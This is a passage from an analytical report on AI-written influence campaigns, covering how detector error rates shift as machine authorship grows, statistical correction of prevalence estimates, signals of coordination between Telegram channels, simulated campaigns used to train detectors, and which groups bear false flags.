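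Evidence from other campaigns suggests that writing with AI hasn't brought larger audiences. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) conclude that AI has made campaigns faster and larger, but that their content remains low-quality. The analysis company Graphika, where they work, examined nine ongoing campaigns, all of which had increased their use of AI. The Chinese user's reports to ChatGPT recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

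The Rybar tweets suggest that an operator who uses a language model to write posts still needs an audience. All six tweets came from the same prompt, but one got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 on an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample, but the difference fits Anthropic's finding that campaigns reached the most real people when state broadcasters carried their content.

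Some campaigns may be producing better content. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* reports that Russian and Chinese accounts on X are adapting to stand out from low-quality AI content and avoid detection. The company offers its full findings only on request, so outsiders can't easily check how reliably it identified those accounts.

The small effects seen so far don't refute the warning about swarms, because hardly any of the known campaigns used agents that could build an audience by themselves. Schroeder and colleagues make conditional predictions, and a documented swarm that attracted many real followers would support those predictions much more strongly than anything published so far.

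Engagement is also a poor measure of some harms. Harassment can silence a dissident without reaching a wider audience, and the Chinese user claimed that some targets had posted less or given up. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think it is aimed at the software that collects training data for language models. If they are right, the number of human readers is a poor guide to whether the network is working.

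## How do detector gaps distort the monitoring of campaigns?

Investigators have exposed several campaigns that switched to language models partway through or used them more over time. Monitors usually track such campaigns by counting flagged items each month. If a detector has different error rates on human and machine writing, that count can rise or fall just because the authorship has changed.

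### A rise that never happened

Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 false and 1,000 true articles every month. It uses the RoBERTa detector from Su, Zhuo and colleagues' 2023 study, which flagged 77.97% of human-written falsehoods and 99.88% of ChatGPT's. It also wrongly flagged 19.09% of accurate human-written articles and 75.76% of accurate articles that ChatGPT had reworded. In the first month, machines write 10% of the articles of each kind, so the number of correct flags is:

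1,000 × (0.9 × 0.7797 + 0.1 × 0.9988) ≈ 802

Some months later, machines write 60%.

| | 10% machine-written | 60% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| False articles received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 802 | 911 |
| Wrong flags | 248 | 531 |
| Precision | 76% | 63% |

The monitor's chart shows a 37% rise in suspected falsehoods, although the number of actual falsehoods has not risen. Almost three-quarters of the extra flags are on accurate articles.

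The even split between true and false articles makes the distortion look smaller than it would usually be. If only 1% of the articles were false, the detector would flag 25% of all articles in the first month and 53% in the later month.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. In Mehdiyev's test, DeBERTa caught about 97% of human-written falsehoods and about 60% of Claude's rewrites. At those rates, the same change in authorship would cut correct flags from 933 to 748, and a monitor might report that falsehoods were declining.

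### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The standard solution, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, starts from the two sources of flags:

flagged rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Here prevalence is the true share of harmful items. Solving for it gives:

prevalence = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

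In the first month, the detector flags 52.5% of the articles, and the formula gives (0.525 − 0.248) / (0.802 − 0.248) = 0.50, which is correct.

The correction can be large. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applies it to a model's labels for Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, which lowers the estimated share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%. The result also depends on which annotator's labels are treated as correct. The corrected share of educational posts is 12.7% with one annotator's labels and 24.0% with the other's.

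The formula assumes that recall and the false-positive rate haven't changed since they were measured. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares this with another common assumption, that a given classifier score always means the same probability of harm. A change in authorship breaks both assumptions. The table applies each method to the later month, when half the articles are still false.

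| Method | Estimated share of false articles |
|---|---|
| Count the flags | 72% |
| Correct with the first month's error rates | 85% |
| Assume a flag is as likely to be right as in the first month, and an unflagged article as likely to be false | 61% |
| Correct with the later month's error rates | 50% |

Correcting the number of flags with old error rates is worse than not correcting it at all, because the formula counts the whole rise in flags as a rise in falsehoods, then scales that rise up to allow for the falsehoods the detector misses.

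A better classifier reduces the error that a wrong assumption causes. In simulated data where the harmful share rose from 20% to 60%, Wu and Resnick deliberately used a method whose assumption was wrong. It estimated the new share at 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one. They also calibrated Perspective on human labels for comments from August 2021 and applied it to comments on news topics from 2022. They estimated that 12.93% of the comments on YouTube were toxic, 9.39% on Twitter and 7.75% on Reddit. ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of 2022, so a shift from human to machine authorship can hardly have affected those estimates. The same can't be assumed for later comments if the calibration still dates from 2021.

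### Why each origin needs its own error rates

A detector's overall error rates are averages over the human and machine text it receives. If machines write a share *a* of the false items and a share *b* of the true ones, then:

recall = (1 − *a*) × recall on human text + *a* × recall on machine text

false-positive rate = (1 − *b*) × rate on human text + *b* × rate on machine text

A monitor that has separate rates for each origin can update the averages as the shares *a* and *b* change. The two shares can differ because a campaign may adopt language models faster than newspapers do. They are hard to estimate because origin detectors are unreliable, but a monitor could at least try a range of plausible values and report how much the result changes.

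The rates for machine text also go out of date whenever people move to a new model, because the mix of models producing the text changes. The same DeBERTa detector did much worse on Claude's rewrites than on GPT-4o's.

A monitor can avoid estimating *a* and *b* by having people label a new random sample of incoming items and measuring the overall error rates again. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this at Pinterest. Every day, the company samples content that users saw and has a language model label it under a written policy. People then check a random part of the sample. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure, and applies the formula only when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence or the model's labels drift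 too far from the human ones.

For rare harms, that threshold is easy to cross. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, one view in 1,000 breaks the rules, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of the detections wrong and nearly double the measured prevalence. Missed violations matter much less, since a recall of 90% lowers the figure by only a tenth. When measured prevalence jumps, the staff therefore relabel the same items and have specialists check the most influential ones before accepting the rise as real.

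The formula also becomes more sensitive to error as a detector gets worse. In the news example, the gap between recall and the false-positive rate shrinks from 55 points to 38 as machine writing spreads. If the monitor's estimate of the later false-positive rate were wrong by five points in either direction, the corrected prevalence could range from 42% to 56%. The formula cannot give a useful estimate when a detector flags nothing. In one batch from *Catching One in Five* (2026), which concerns errors by AI agents that handle transactions, the automatic judge raised no flags, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The corrected estimate was zero or below.

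### Making the detector less sensitive to authorship

The correction works better if the detector already treats human and machine text alike. Adding accurate machine-written articles to the training data helps, as does leaving all machine text out of it. The table repeats the trend calculation with rates from Su, Cardie and Nakov's experiments, which also used RoBERTa, celebrity news and the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

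| Training data | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Change in all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written real news; fakes half by people, half by ChatGPT | 802 → 911 | 248 → 531 | +37% |
| Human-written news only | 786 → 824 | 167 → 186 | +6% |
| Equal parts of all four groups | 855 → 932 | 314 → 213 | −2% |

The detector trained on the even mix looks best only because its rising recall and falling false-positive rate happen to cancel out. If 1% of the articles were false, most flags would be wrong, and this detector's total flags would fall by about 31%, while the total for the detector trained on human news would rise by 11%. Someone monitoring rare falsehoods would therefore get a steadier trend from human-only training, at least against a generator like that one.

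A single accuracy figure doesn't show such differences. The accuracy of the detector behind the 37% rise falls only from 78% in the first month to 69% in the later one, but its wrong flags double. Developers should report recall and the false-positive rate separately for human text and for each model's text. Each rate needs about 385 examples for a margin of five percentage points, so measuring both rates for four origins (people and three models) would require about 3,080 labelled texts. Every important new model would require more.

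Matched pairs, such as those in Ali and colleagues' Urdu collections, make these comparisons fairer. But they measure only the effect of rewording, so a test also needs stories that a model invented.

Another kind of repair changes the trained classifier directly. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on human comments from the Jigsaw collection and, separately, on ToxiGen's GPT-3 statements. They altered the wording of test texts until the classifiers got them wrong, then looked for the attention heads responsible, which are small components that let a model relate words in a text to one another. Switching off the two most vulnerable heads raised RoBERTa's accuracy on altered Jigsaw comments from 0% to 73% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones by only 0.6 points.

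That low cost is misleading, because 92% of the ordinary comments were harmless. The researchers also measured the cost on sets with other proportions. It was 1.67 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and 36.88 points when 90% were. If *R* is the loss of accuracy on toxic comments and *H* the loss on harmless ones, then:

0.1*R* + 0.9*H* = 1.67

0.9*R* + 0.1*H* = 36.88

The solution is *R* ≈ 41 and *H* ≈ −3. A similar calculation from RoBERTa's other scores shows that it originally caught about 63% of the toxic comments, so after the repair it caught only about one in five. At least three-quarters of the altered comments that had fooled it were harmless. Much of the apparent recovery may therefore have occurred because the classifier mostly stopped flagging comments.

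On the GPT-3 statements, the best remedy was to add altered examples to the training data. Accuracy on altered text rose from near zero to 45% for BERT and 59% for RoBERTa, with no loss on unaltered text. On the human comments, the same remedy lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. The two collections differ in subject as well as authorship, so this doesn't show that machine text needs a different remedy. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also trained and tested each classifier on the same collection, so their results don't show whether either remedy helps a classifier trained on human posts to classify machine-written ones.

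### Detecting coordination

Monitors can also look for accounts that act together, whether people or machines write their posts. Shared links and mutual replies set the fox8 bots apart, although Yang and Menczer warned that these signals might not identify other botnets.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested five coordination signals on 1.07 million Telegram messages in English and Russian. The messages came from 195 public channels and were posted during the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts in 2025. The researchers inserted campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels into copies of this data. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, wrote the campaign messages, which made fictional claims and were never posted on Telegram. Because the researchers had created the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign.

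For four of the signals, the detector counts the matching messages *c* between two channels and divides by their activity:

strength of tie = *c* / √(*n*₁ · *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of original posts by each channel. Twenty matches give a tie strength of 0.2 between two channels with 100 posts each, but only 0.01 between two channels with 2,000 posts each. Without this adjustment for post counts, large news channels that covered the same events looked more coordinated than the campaigns. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

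| Signal | What counts as a match | AUC when the campaign showed the signal | AUC when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | The same words within an hour | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | The same web address within an hour | 1.00 | About 0.5 |
| Synchronised posting | Posts in the same two minutes more often than activity predicts | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |

The other two signals are similar wording and similar meaning. Similar wording worked fairly well on paraphrased posts about a named organization (AUC of 0.86 to 0.93), but less well on small campaigns and vague claims. The meaning signal uses a model that turns sentences in many languages into lists of numbers, giving translations similar lists. It found every campaign in which each channel posted the claim four times a day, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

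Quieter campaigns were much harder to detect. For one of them, the AUC for meaning was still 0.87, but on average only 3% of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. To catch eight of the campaign's ten channels, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the 195 real channels. That is about 32 wrong flags, or four for every correct one.

A high score doesn't prove deception. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that some coordinated patterns arise without manipulation. Volunteers for a charity may share the same link within minutes of each other, and newspapers print the same agency report.

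### Can simulated campaigns train detectors for real ones?

Real campaigns with known members are scarce, so researchers have begun to simulate them. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a social platform with up to 100,000 agents and recorded each step from an operator's post to its effect on a simulated reader. They argue that analysts can't identify a campaign run by coordinated agents from isolated messages, and must study behaviour across accounts and over time. The simulation measures influence on artificial readers, but it doesn't test detectors or estimate persuasion in the real world.

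A simulated background can make detection look harder than it is. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also had Qwen write the posts of 100 simulated ordinary Telegram channels and put their campaigns among them. The detector that compares meaning had found the same kind of campaign perfectly in real data, but here its AUC was about 0.6. The simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times more similar in meaning than the real ones, because one model wrote all their posts in response to the same news. The campaign channels also published more routine posts than in the earlier test, which diluted the signal. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that real platforms could become more uniform as more people write with language models.

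*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) provides the best evidence that simulation can help. The researchers modelled simulated accounts on 12 real Twitter campaigns. Each account chose the emotion, type and timing of its next post, and a language model wrote the text. The accounts learned to win engagement, avoid detection or both, while detectors learned to catch them. The researchers then trained a final detector on all these accounts, from easiest to hardest, and tested it on real campaigns. The table gives macro F1 on sets with equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts.

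| Detector | Familiar campaigns | Campaigns by an unfamiliar actor |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Text, timing and sharing; trained on the 12 real campaigns | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| IOHunter, text and links between accounts | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Text, timing and sharing; trained on simulated accounts | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Training on simulations therefore helped a lot with real campaigns. But IOHunter did almost as well without them by using the network of accounts, and the 0.02 difference is within the variation between training runs. Text alone was close to useless on an unfamiliar actor.

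All the real campaigns come from archives that Twitter released between 2018 and 2021, before chatbots, so the test can't show how the detector would do on a campaign written by a current model. In training, a language model wrote the simulated accounts' new posts, while the ordinary accounts were real, so the detector could have learned to treat machine style as a sign of a campaign. That can't explain its results on the real campaigns, but it could have helped with the simulated ones, where Tian and Rizoiu report that the share of missed accounts fell from 43% to 15%.

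Monitors may benefit when accounts seek only engagement. Simulated accounts that learned to do this became easier to catch because they adopted the fast, emotional retweeting typical of the archived campaigns.

### Who pays for the errors

A biased detector can wrongly flag honest writers who use a language model, without their knowing that the model's wording is the cause. At the 2023 rates, an accurate article was about four times as likely to be wrongly flagged after ChatGPT had reworded it. Second-language writers have more reason than most to ask for such help, so they would probably be wrongly flagged more often. The news experiments have no data on writers' first languages, so they can't show how much more often.

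Detectors of coordination also make more errors on some groups than on others. In the search for the quiet Telegram campaign, comparing channels by meaning wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Comparing them by wording during the June 2025 war wrongly flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli rates are rough because there were only eight Israeli channels. The channels most at risk repeat the same sources as their neighbours, so a monitor that didn't check errors by group could mistake a political community for a campaign.

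People whom a campaign has persuaded are also at risk of being wrongly flagged. In one test in the Telegram simulation, roughly 65 ordinary channels were wrongly flagged in each run, and 11 of them had restated the campaign's claim after seeing it. Olejnik and colleagues describe a related problem, "cyborg propaganda", in which real people use authentic accounts to post coordinated messages that an AI system has shaped centrally.

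A monitor that looks mainly for machine style or automated behaviour can miss campaigns run by hand. For example, accounts linked to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, in Twitter's archive posted 87% of their tweets through Twitter's own website or web app, and only 14% were retweets. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary accounts, the detector trained on real campaigns missed 58% of the GRU accounts. Training on simulations reduced that to 27%. But if 1% of a million accounts belonged to such a campaign, the better detector would catch 7,300 of the campaign's 10,000 accounts and wrongly flag 99,000 ordinary ones.

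Reviewers can check only a limited number of accounts, so accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to a detector's practical value. Wei and colleagues call for evaluations that account for limited budgets and for risks across the whole information ecosystem. They also note that attackers can fake shares and other engagement, so behavioural evidence needs testing against manipulation too.

### What each organization can see

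| | Usually visible | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Posts, sharing, login data and audiences on their own service | Prompts, and activity on other services |
| Model providers | Prompts and answers on their own models | Where the text ends up, unless they search for it; text from other models |
| Outside researchers | Public posts they can still collect | Login data, prompts and most audience data |

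Outside researchers have the least access to data. Olejnik and colleagues point out that restricted access and scattered data can hide how a campaign moves between platforms, and that some signals become clear only after the campaign has ended. Telegram publishes no data on the channels it removes. Researchers can still test detectors independently, as in the Telegram experiment, and publish error rates that a company might prefer not to disclose.

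No single organization has all the information needed for a good prevalence estimate. A platform can count its flags, draw a random sample and have people label it, but it can't reliably tell which items a model wrote. A model provider could compare that sample with its own records or check longer texts for a watermark, which would help the platform calculate separate error rates for that provider's text. Text from models that people run privately would stay mixed in with human writing.
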